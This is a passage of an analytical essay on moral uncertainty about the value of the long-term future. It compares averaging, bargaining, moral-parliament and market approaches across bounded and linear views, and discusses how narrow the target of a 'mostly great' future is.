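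### Lockhart's rule and the menu of options

Ted Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories gives every view the same range of scores, with 1 for that view's best available option and 0 for its worst. The person then averages each option's scores, weighted by credence in each view. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare this to range voting, in which every voter scores the candidates on the same fixed scale.

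With only two options, the guarantee scores 1 on the bounded view and 0 on the linear view, and the gamble scores the reverse. The bounded view's tiny preference therefore counts as much as the linear view's large one, which is equivalent to setting k to about 1.5 × 10^-21. The choice then depends only on credence, as it does under My Favourite Theory.

Adding a third option can change this, even if nobody would choose it.

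| Option added to the guarantee and the gamble | Gap between those two on the bounded view, rescaled | Gap on the linear view, rescaled | Credence in the linear view needed to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A guaranteed 1% of potential | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A civilisation of one average galaxy | 4 × 10^-10 | 0.29 | 10^-9 |
| Extinction | 2 × 10^-22 | 0.29 | 6 × 10^-22 |

When extinction is one of the options, the bounded view's scale has to run from extinction to a vast civilisation, and the gap between the guarantee and the gamble almost disappears on that scale. Someone with p = 0.1 would initially choose the guarantee, but would switch to the gamble after learning that she could also destroy civilisation.

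In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) objects that the ranking of two actions shouldn't depend on which other actions are available. He adds that the rule can assign inconsistent values and lead people to courses of action worse than others they could have taken. The inconsistency appears in the table, where the gap between the same two futures is as large on the bounded view as on the linear view in the first row, but about 10^21 times smaller on the bounded view than on the linear view in the last.

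Lockhart defends the rule as fair competition between theories, like an election that counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. For theories that really can't be compared, they would equalise variance instead. With only two options, that would make no difference, because the variance depends only on the gap between their values.

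They also tentatively defend normalising over the menu instead of over all conceivable options, although MacAskill and Ord preferred the broader method in their paper with Cotton-Barratt. A person can roughly survey the options in front of her but has little idea where they rank among all conceivable ones. They see the rule as a way to reach a decision, not a claim about how the theories compare, so they don't consider it inconsistent for the scale to change between menus.

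This defence is less helpful when it is unclear which options count. A civilisation that can settle the stars can presumably also destroy itself. If self-destruction counts as an option, the linear view always decides the gamble over cosmic shares. Otherwise, the decision depends on the credence in each view.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest repairing this by setting the scale using only options that no other option beats on every view. All three additions in the table are worse than the guarantee and the gamble on both views, so the repair would return the threshold to 0.5 in every row. But other additions could still move the threshold. Suppose the civilisation could also take an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. This option is the best on the linear view, and with p = 0.1, adding it would make Lockhart's rule favour the gamble on 80% or 5%, even with the repair.

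### Bargaining over a single choice

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a different approach, which treats moral views as parties to a negotiation. They begin with a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Each option then gets a score, found by taking each view's gain over the disagreement point, raising it to the power of the credence in that view, and multiplying the results. For the bounded and linear views, the score is

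(B − B_d)^(1−p) × (L − L_d)^p

where B_d and L_d are the values of the disagreement point. The best option, or lottery over options, is the one with the highest score. This is a version of the Nash bargaining solution from economics. It requires no exchange rate, because doubling every value on the linear view multiplies all the scores by the same number.

But moral views don't actually negotiate, so nothing determines what would happen if they failed to agree. One possibility is to assign each view the value of its worst available option in that case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that a choice between two options then becomes a lottery, in which each view's preferred option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that view. Whatever the stakes, someone with p = 0.1 would have a 10% chance of taking the gamble on 80% or 5%, and a 10% chance of giving up a guaranteed 30%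 for an even chance of 80% or extinction.

The result changes if the disagreement point is extinction. Both options in the gamble over cosmic shares are then almost equally large gains on the bounded view, so any credence in the linear view above about 6 × 10^-22 is enough to favor the gamble. If the gamble's bad outcome is extinction, the person should refuse it when p is below 0.6, accept it when p is above 0.8, and use a lottery in between. These verdicts are close to the mixture's at k = 1, where the threshold for risking extinction is 0.83.

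### Bargaining over survival and use together

Bargaining is more useful when there is something to exchange. Suppose that, before it settles the stars, the civilisation must also decide whether to take a precaution. Without the precaution, it has a 20% chance of going extinct. The precaution removes this risk but makes a quarter of the reachable stars permanently unusable. Taking the precaution is much better on the bounded view but slightly worse on the linear view, because it keeps 75% of the future's value instead of an expected 80%.

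| Decisions | Bounded value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution and guaranteed share | almost 1 | 0.225 |
| Precaution and gamble over shares | lower by about 2 × 10^-22 | 0.319 |
| No precaution and guaranteed share | 0.8 | 0.240 |
| No precaution and gamble over shares | 0.8 | 0.340 |

Suppose each view has a delegate. The bounded view's delegate loses about 2 × 10^-22 by conceding the gamble and gets a precaution worth 0.2 in return. The linear view's delegate loses 0.021 by accepting the precaution but gains 0.094 from the gamble. Both delegates therefore have good reason to agree to the precaution and the gamble together.

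The bargaining formula selects this combination for any p between about 10^-21 and 0.81, if the disagreement point gives each view its worst result among the options that no other option beats on both views. The linear view therefore decides the use choice even at a very small credence, and the formula needs no exchange rate. The mixture at k = 1 selects the same combination for any p up to 0.90. But if an everyday benefit sets k at 4 × 10^22, the mixture rejects the precaution even at a tiny credence in the linear view, while the bargain's result stays the same.

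The agreement depends on settling both choices together. If a person with equal credence in the two views bargains over each choice separately, she tosses one coin to decide whether to take the precaution and another to decide whether to take the gamble. Her expected result is 0.9 on the bounded view and 0.281 on the linear view. Both are worse than if she took both the precaution and the gamble.

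Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to reduce extinction risk. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters most on the utilitarian view and the killing matters most on the common-sense view, so in a joint bargain she would fund the work on extinction risk and refuse to kill. If she bargains over the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each. In the joint bargain, the utilitarian view decides the choice about survival because the common-sense view has little at stake in it. With the precaution, the linear view gives way on survival instead.

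My Favourite Theory has a similar problem. Gustafsson imagines someone with equal credence in two theories who is about to read a new argument for one of them but doesn't know which one. Suppose the argument will raise her credence in either the linear or the bounded view to 0.6, and she will then follow that view on both the precaution and the gamble. If the linear view is correct, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it, so her plan has an expected linear value of 0.6 × 0.340 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.294. If the bounded view is correct, her plan's expected value on that view is 0.92. She would do better on both views by taking both the precaution and the gamble, whichever view the argument supports.

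### The moral parliament

The moral parliament, which Bostrom proposed and developed with Ord, is a less formal way to strike such deals. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates can negotiate, trade votes and suggest compromises before they vote. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so an option with very little support can't win by luck.

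With p = 0.1, the linear view has 10 delegates out of 100. If the parliament considers only the gamble over cosmic shares, those 10 have nothing to trade and the guarantee wins. If it also considers the precaution, the other 90 delegates believe there is a 10% chance that the vote will go against it, which would mean an expected loss of 0.02 for them. They can remove this danger by supporting the gamble, and they lose almost nothing by doing so.

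Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament faces a dilemma over how many choices to consider at once. If it decides them one at a time, it can make a series of decisions that every delegate thinks is worse than another series. Deciding everything a person will ever face in one session avoids this problem, but nobody could work out the result. Three or more views can also lead to circular majorities.

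*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) uses a market instead of a parliament. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence in that theory, and trades only when both sides gain. A donor with p = 0.1 and $1 million might have one representative who wants to prevent extinction and another who wants to improve the futures that follow survival. If neither would gain from a trade, $900,000 goes to preventing extinction and $100,000 to improving those futures. Under the mixture, the donor would give everything to whichever cause had the higher average value, unless further donations to it became less useful.

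The representatives would make a deal if their projects worked against each other. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, a donor is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If one representative funded fertility treatment and the other funded contraception, the effects would cancel out, so both would prefer to buy bed nets that protect children from malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues also suggest that someone who faces several choices should, by default, give priority in each to the view that has more at stake there than in her other choices. That would leave the gamble over cosmic shares to the linear view and the precaution to the bounded view.

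Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one form of averaging. Besides the problem of small worlds, they object to how bargaining handles risk. Someone who splits a budget between two charities because she is unsure which matters more is rarely as happy to give everything to one chosen by a weighted coin toss, yet their bargaining rule can rate the two options equally. They also find that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than averaging does, which they consider the best reason someone might have to disagree with them.

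### Trades with larger universes

Delegates might also trade influence between possible universes. The writer Wei Dai illustrates this with two people who don't yet know whether the universe can support about 10^120 operations or a vastly larger number, and who think the two equally likely. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future.

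They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom is happy with these terms because much more is at stake for him in the large universe.

Dai realised that delegates in a moral parliament would make the same kind of deal. Those who cared about vast resources would trade their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Our best evidence now suggests our universe can support only a finite amount of computation, so other delegates would control the parliament in it. Similar reasoning underlies the argument that a fair normalisation gives an unbounded view little influence in a universe like ours.

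How much the linear view would lose depends on what the other delegates want. Suppose the parliament once thought two universes equally likely, a small one with 10^22 reachable stars and a large one with far more, and a civilisation would face the same choices in both. The bounded view's delegates care equally about the gamble on 80% or extinction in each universe, so they could give up control over it in the large universe in exchange for control in the small one, and the linear view's delegates would gladly agree.

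The gamble over cosmic shares is worth only 1.8 × 10^-22 to the bounded view's delegates. They would offer at most about a 4 in 10^22 chance of deciding the extinction gamble in the large universe in exchange for control over the cosmic shares gamble in the small one. The linear view's delegates should accept only if the large universe had more than about 3 × 10^43 reachable stars. If it were only moderately larger than the small one, they would therefore trade away their influence over survival in the small universe, but keep their influence over how well a vast civilisation uses its stars. The larger universe in Dai's example has far more than 10^43 reachable stars, so they would trade away both. Delegates with Eve's values would also give up much more for nearby resources than the bounded view's delegates.

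Dai still cared about wasted resources in our universe and asked whether this was a mistake. The deal was only hypothetical, so it binds someone only under something like updateless decision theory, on which a person follows the policy she would have chosen before learning which possibility was real. Dai knew of no specific argument against applying the theory here, but found the conclusion counterintuitive and thought the theory might be wrong.

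One reader argued that a parliament able to make deals could agree on a single goal that took later discoveries into account, and that this would be better than an unconditional transfer of power. Another replied that both groups would still want a deal that left Tom's delegates with less power in a small universe. A third suggested that the parliament might be the wrong model. Dai had also become more sceptical of it, but thought the problem could affect other approaches. Without trades, a person may choose one option even though every theory she believes in ranks another at least as high, but if she allows trades, she may have to stop caring about resources in our universe.

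Another objection was that people might be unable to keep their side of the bargain. If the universe turned out to be huge, someone who tried to devote far more of her life to the long term might exhaust herself and achieve less. She would then have nothing to offer in return for neglecting the long term in a small universe. Another reader thought the universe was almost certainly infinite, which might reverse the argument's conclusion. Someone replied that the universe's accelerating expansion still limits how much of it we can reach.

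In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and looks for ways our decisions might affect larger universes directly. For example, we might be living in a simulation run in a much richer universe, and be able to leave it or influence what happens outside. Dai suggests that our superintelligent descendants could spend some of this universe's resources on finding out. This would be easy to get wrong, so Dai's practical priority is to improve civilisation's ability to reason about philosophy, partly by building AI that can correct its users' philosophical mistakes. On this proposal, using our own stars well would still matter a lot under the linear view, because wasting them would leave fewer resources for the search.

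## How narrow the target of a good future becomes

If civilisation survives, fills the reachable universe and creates nothing bad, but nobody tries especially hard to find out what would be best, the result could be close to the best feasible future or fall far short of it. Forethought calls a future mostly great if it has at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, and a eutopia if it has at least 90%.

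A moral view is easygoing if it counts many likely futures as mostly great, and fussy if it counts few. Forethought tests a view against the range of futures that could follow survival if people put no more serious effort than they do today into promoting the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. The view is fussy if the futures it counts as mostly great have a combined probability below about 1% in that range.

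Few people have intuitions that are fussy in this sense. Value is defined by gambles, so a future falls short of mostly great only if a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Forethought accepts that it is hard to believe this gamble would be better than many futures that seem wonderful. The bounded view supports that intuition as long as those futures contain nothing bad, but the linear view does not.

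### The score of a surviving future on the mixture

On the mixture, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth (1−p) + p·k. A surviving, saturated future is worth (1−p) + p·k·f. Dividing its value by that of the best feasible future gives its score:

score = [(1−p) + p·k·f] / [(1−p) + p·k]

For someone with a credence of 1/3 in the linear view, a civilisation that achieves 1% of its potential (f = 0.01) scores 0.67 at k = 1, which is mostly great, but 0.03 at k = 100, which is nearly worthless compared with the best.

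The higher exchange rate raises the civilisation's value from 0.67 to 1.00, but it raises the value of the best feasible future from 1 to 34. Both values are in units of the bounded view's gap between extinction and the best feasible future.

Solving the formula for f gives the share of potential that a saturated future needs. To be mostly great, it needs

f ≥ 0.5 − 0.5·(1−p)/(p·k)

and to be a eutopia, it needs

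f ≥ 0.9 − 0.1·(1−p)/(p·k)

| Credence in the linear view (p) | Exchange rate (k) | Share needed to be mostly great | Share needed to be a eutopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | any | any |
| 1/3 | 1 | any | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | any | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 1 | any | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The target can shrink suddenly as k grows. As long as p·k is no larger than 1−p, every saturated future is mostly great, even one that wastes almost all its stars. With p = 1/3, this holds up to k = 2. At k = 2.5, a saturated future must achieve at least 10% of its potential to be mostly great. If most likely futures achieve less than that, the mixture becomes much harder to satisfy over a range of k far smaller than the disagreement between normalisations.

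Forethought gives a similar example with equal credence in one linear and two bounded views. At k = 1, common-sense utopia averages (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.0001)/3 = 0.533, so even a society around one star is mostly great. At k = 100 relative to both bounded views, it would score only 0.016. Forethought concludes that the fairest ways of averaging are fussy because they set k above 1. But a mixture with k above 1 isn't always fussy, since someone with p = 0.1 could set k at 5 and still count every saturated future as mostly great.

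### Measuring from a future that is already vast

A civilisation that is certain to survive has no reason to measure its options from extinction. Its worst realistic outcome might be to fill a single galaxy. If we measure from a saturated future with share f₀ instead, the score becomes

(p·k·f − p·k·f₀) / (p·k − p·k·f₀) = (f − f₀)/(1 − f₀)

The bounded term cancels in the subtraction, and p·k cancels in the division. If f₀ is close to zero, the score is f. The civilisation at 1% of potential now scores 0.01 whether k is 1 or 100, and whether p is 0.9 or one in a million. For any positive p and k, the target is then as narrow as it is under the linear view alone.

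This result is very slightly idealised, because a civilisation of one average galaxy is 5 × 10^-13 short of the ceiling on the illustrative curve. The linear term dominates unless p·k/(1−p) is about that small.

The two scores describe different gambles. A score of 0.67, measured from extinction at p = 1/3 and k = 1, means that the civilisation is as good as a 67% chance of the best feasible future and a 33% chance of extinction. A score of 0.01, measured from one galaxy, means that it is as good as a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of filling one galaxy. The scores are consistent because failure means extinction in the first gamble but still leaves a flourishing galaxy in the second.

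The right starting point is extinction for a survival choice and a saturated future for a use choice. If the person with p = 1/3 and k = 1 used the score of 0.01 to decide how much to spend on protecting this civilisation, she would undervalue its survival by a factor of 67. If she used the score of 0.67 to decide how to use the stars, she might think most of the value had already been gained, when 99% of the value that the decision could affect had not.

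Neither score is enough for a choice that involves both survival and use, because the gaps they measure have different sizes. The formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* adds up changes in value instead of comparing percentages. Suppose civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving and would then achieve 1% of its potential (f = 0.01). With p = 1/3 and k = 1, cutting the risk of extinction by five percentage points gains 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.034, and raising f to 0.11 gains 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.030, so the two projects are almost equally good. With k = 100, the gains are 0.05 and 3.0, so improving the use of the stars is 60 times as good.

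### Most of the galaxies, used well

On the linear view, f is the share of the reachable stars that a civilisation uses, multiplied by how well it uses them on average. Both numbers have to be high. A mostly great future requires at least 10 billion galaxies, even if the civilisation uses them perfectly. A civilisation that uses 70% of the stars 70% as well as possible falls just short of a mostly great future, with an f of 49%. A eutopia requires about 95% on both numbers.

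Forethought thinks settling other star systems is feasible, and even likely, if humanity survives. If so, using them well is the harder requirement. Because the linear view values each region independently, some arrangement of matter and energy must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best feasible future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Forethought suggests the arrangement could be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss.

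Many people would find a universe of identical copies a disappointing ideal. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) calls this the monoculture problem and shows that almost every existing theory of population ethics has it. The essay compares a world of very good and extremely diverse lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is a copy of the best-off person from the first. The second world has more total wellbeing, a higher average and greater equality, but the first seems better.

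The essay proposes a view on which similar experiences add less and less value, so a world is better if it covers more of the range of good experiences. Value levels off separately for each kind of experience, not for humanity's total. A monoculture that scored 100% on the linear view could therefore be a failure on this one. If there were a hundred equally important and very different kinds of experience, a civilisation that produced only one of them could reach at most 1% of the possible value. Valuing variety changes which futures count as good, but it doesn't obviously make the target wider.

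### How far the best uses exceed the likely ones

Forethought expects value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than almost all the others. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern, and the quality of experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life, though Forethought suspects that both were exaggerating.

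One survey asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, and more than half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the next. If these answers were accurate and intensity followed a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed curve, the tail would be so heavy that average intensity would be infinite unless intensity had an upper limit. It seems more likely that people are poor at estimating such ratios. Also, an experience that is twice as intense need not be twice as valuable.

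*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a more extreme claim, which it calls Extremity of the Best. The claim concerns the distribution of how efficiently future people are likely to turn resources into value, given the evidence we have now. Some uses of resources have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. According to the claim, the average efficiency of these uses is less than a thousandth of the average among uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best.

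The paper warns against inferring this claim from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, since it doesn't follow that almost all likely ones are. General Motors makes working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car. This comparison is less reassuring about Forethought's test for fussiness, which assumes that few people are trying to bring about the best outcome, because General Motors is trying to make cars. The test's force depends on how closely the things people want for other reasons resemble the things that are best.

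Some evidence also suggests that experiences vary less than the fat-tailed picture implies. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, a pattern called the Weber-Fechner law, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. But the law may hold only within each kind of experience, not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be vastly better than eating ice cream.

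People's preferences about their own lives support the same conclusion. Suppose someone could have either ten years as good as the best moments of her life so far, or three days of the best possible experience followed by the rest of the ten years in a state no better than being unconscious. If the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as the best she had known, the three days would be worth more. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten good years intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse.

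That intuition may reflect a lack of imagination. People did not evolve to be as happy as possible. A predator can destroy all of an animal's chances of reproducing in minutes, but nothing can improve them by a comparable amount so quickly, which may explain why humans feel terrible pain more easily than rapturous joy. Other kinds of mind might have joys as intense as our worst pains. The question is even harder to answer on theories that value satisfied preferences or goods such as the appreciation of beauty, and *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism about the claim.

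The target can still be narrow when the gap is less than a thousandfold. Suppose a civilisation uses every star, some in the best way and the rest in an ordinary way. If ordinary uses are a tenth as good as the best, the civilisation is mostly great on the linear view only if at least 44% of the stars go to the best use. If they are a thousandth as good, the figure is 50%. The target is much wider only if ordinary uses are at least half as good as the best, because a civilisation could then be mostly great without using any stars in the best way.

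The size of the gap still greatly affects how much an ordinary future is worth. A civilisation with only ordinary uses has f = 0.1 in one case and 0.001 in the other.

Forethought adds that someone who is unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should expect a fat tail. If the uncertainty is moral, whether she should depends on how she compares value across the views. Suppose she gives equal credence to a view on which the best use is 10 times as good as an ordinary one and a view on which it is 1,000 times as good. If an ordinary use has the same value on both views, the best use is on average 505 times as good, so an ordinary use achieves 0.2% of the best. If the best use has the same value on both, an ordinary use achieves on average 5% of the best.

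*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that holding the value of something ordinary fixed seems to lead to fanaticism. A person who does this should also consider views on which the best use is 100,000 times or ten billion times as good, and it would be hard to justify giving each more extreme view less than a hundredth of the credence of the one before. If credence falls no faster than that, the most extreme views dominate the average, and the expected value of the best use has no finite limit. This is a reason not to rely on uncertainty alone to show that ordinary futures are nearly worthless.

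### Value as a product of factors

A future can also fall short because of one serious flaw. Forethought argues that, on most moral perspectives, the present world already has such a flaw. Someone who cares about animals can point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms every year, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Material abundance might solve some of these problems, but it wouldn't settle what people ought to value.

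Forethought's list of possible future mistakes includes discounting the future when we shouldn't. A society that discounted by 2% a year would give everything after the first 500 years only about 0.004% of the total weight. It could sacrifice nearly all of a billion-year future for a slight improvement in the next few centuries, and the people making that decision might be content with it.

If value is a product of factors, as Forethought suggests, a single flaw can remove most of the value. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

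In the general model, a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average value is 1/2^N. With five factors, the average is about 0.03, a future better than 75% of the others has a value of only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48.

The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile, which has a value of 0.64 with five factors. The results below are scaled so that this future has a value of 1.

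| Number of factors | Average future, as a share of the best feasible | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.08% |

A view with five factors is therefore fussy by the 1% test, and a view with three is not.

If the five-factor model describes the share of potential, and every future is saturated and free of bads, the mixture's target narrows as k rises. For someone with p = 0.1, 100% of futures are mostly great at k = 1, 26% at k = 10, 1.7% at k = 32 and 0.9% at k = 100.

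The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that reasons well about one moral question may also reason well about others, so the factors may be correlated. If all five always had the same value, the average product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, and 13% of futures would be mostly great. In the discussion under MacAskill and finm's summary of the argument, Moorhouse noted that making the factors more correlated can greatly increase the expected value of the future without increasing that of any single factor.

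In the same discussion, Carl Shulman objected to using this kind of fragility as a reason to work on improving the future. If value depends on getting many factors right, improving one will probably still leave the future far from the best, because the others will be wrong. He thought far more value was at stake in worlds where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth would lead people to get things right systematically, as long as no catastrophe interfered.

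The multiplication supports him, because raising one factor from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.52 to the product if the other four are at 0.9, but only 0.006 if they are at 0.3. MacAskill replied that the objection is decisive if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. He also suggested that people could aim to make a difference in worlds where society has got every factor right except one, or try to improve all the factors together.

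This is a toy model, and no evidence shows that five is the right number of factors. But it helps explain why a good future can seem closer than it is. Forethought compares this impression to the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to reset their expectations once they get what they wanted. Someone who imagines a world without today's worst problems may judge it nearly ideal, then notice more faults once she is used to it.

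### A narrow target and the chance of hitting it

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection produced wings more than once without anyone intending it. Forethought uses both examples to show that a narrow target doesn't make a mostly great future unlikely.

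In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the average value of a surviving future below 1% of its potential. He later raised this to close to 10% after considering arguments about whether people would converge on the right values, or reach a good future through compromise. After more detailed analysis, he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. The five-factor model's average of 5% doesn't confirm this estimate, because the model leaves out deliberate efforts to find and promote what is best, which his estimate includes.

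For saturated futures, the mixture is linear in f, so we can substitute an expected share for f in the score formula. With p = 1/3, increasing the expected share from 1% to 10% raises the score only from 0.67 to 0.70 at k = 1, but from 0.03 to 0.12 at k = 100.

The most direct route to the target would be for most people with power to discover what is good and want to promote it, but Forethought thinks this is unlikely. People with different values can agree about health and wealth today because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may end when everyone has plenty and must decide what to do with it. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought expects people's moral views to diverge in a similar way over long reflection.

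If there are objective moral truths, strong arguments might persuade very different people of them, but the truths could be so strange that people would refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people have less reason to resist the conclusions they reach, but they also have less reason to agree with each other.

People might also reach the target by pursuing their own interests, much as trade has made the world richer without anyone aiming at global wealth. Forethought doubts that the link between self-interest and overall value is strong enough. People who want good lives for themselves have little reason to create more good lives, and they might create bad ones, such as digital servants, if they benefited.

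Trade between people with different values is more promising, though it helps least when both sides value resources linearly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds that deals could shift spending from goals only a few people have to goals many share, and that gains are larger when more people hold power.

Forethought thinks that a person could achieve more by improving flourishing in a world where many people's values will converge than by seeking as much power as possible in case a good future requires exactly the right values. In its example, she has a billionth of all global power in a world where nobody else will come to share her values, and the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. Increasing her power a hundredfold would raise that to a millionth. In a world where many people's values will converge, survival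 might be 80% likely and flourishing 10%. Forethought thinks that if she devoted her life to improving flourishing there, she could raise it by more than one part in a million.

### Gains that fall short of the target

Linear value doesn't jump at the 50% or 90% threshold, though both are useful labels. As Forethought points out, going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible future's value is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. On the mixture with p = 1/3 and k = 1, either improvement in f, the share of potential, adds 0.033. A project that doubles f from 0.01 to 0.02 adds a tenth as much, 0.0033, even though the civilisation is still very far from mostly great on the linear view.

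An average share of 7% could mean that every surviving future achieves 7% of its potential, or that 7% of them are the best feasible future and the rest achieve almost nothing. On the linear view, no future is mostly great in the first case, while 7% are in the second. If all the futures are saturated, both prospects are equally good on the mixture.

Someone who tried to maximise the chance of a mostly great future could therefore choose badly. Suppose one plan gives a 40% chance of achieving 55% of potential and a 60% chance of achieving 5%, while another guarantees 45%. On the linear view, only the first plan can lead to a mostly great future, but it achieves 25% of potential on average, so the guaranteed 45% is worth almost twice as much.
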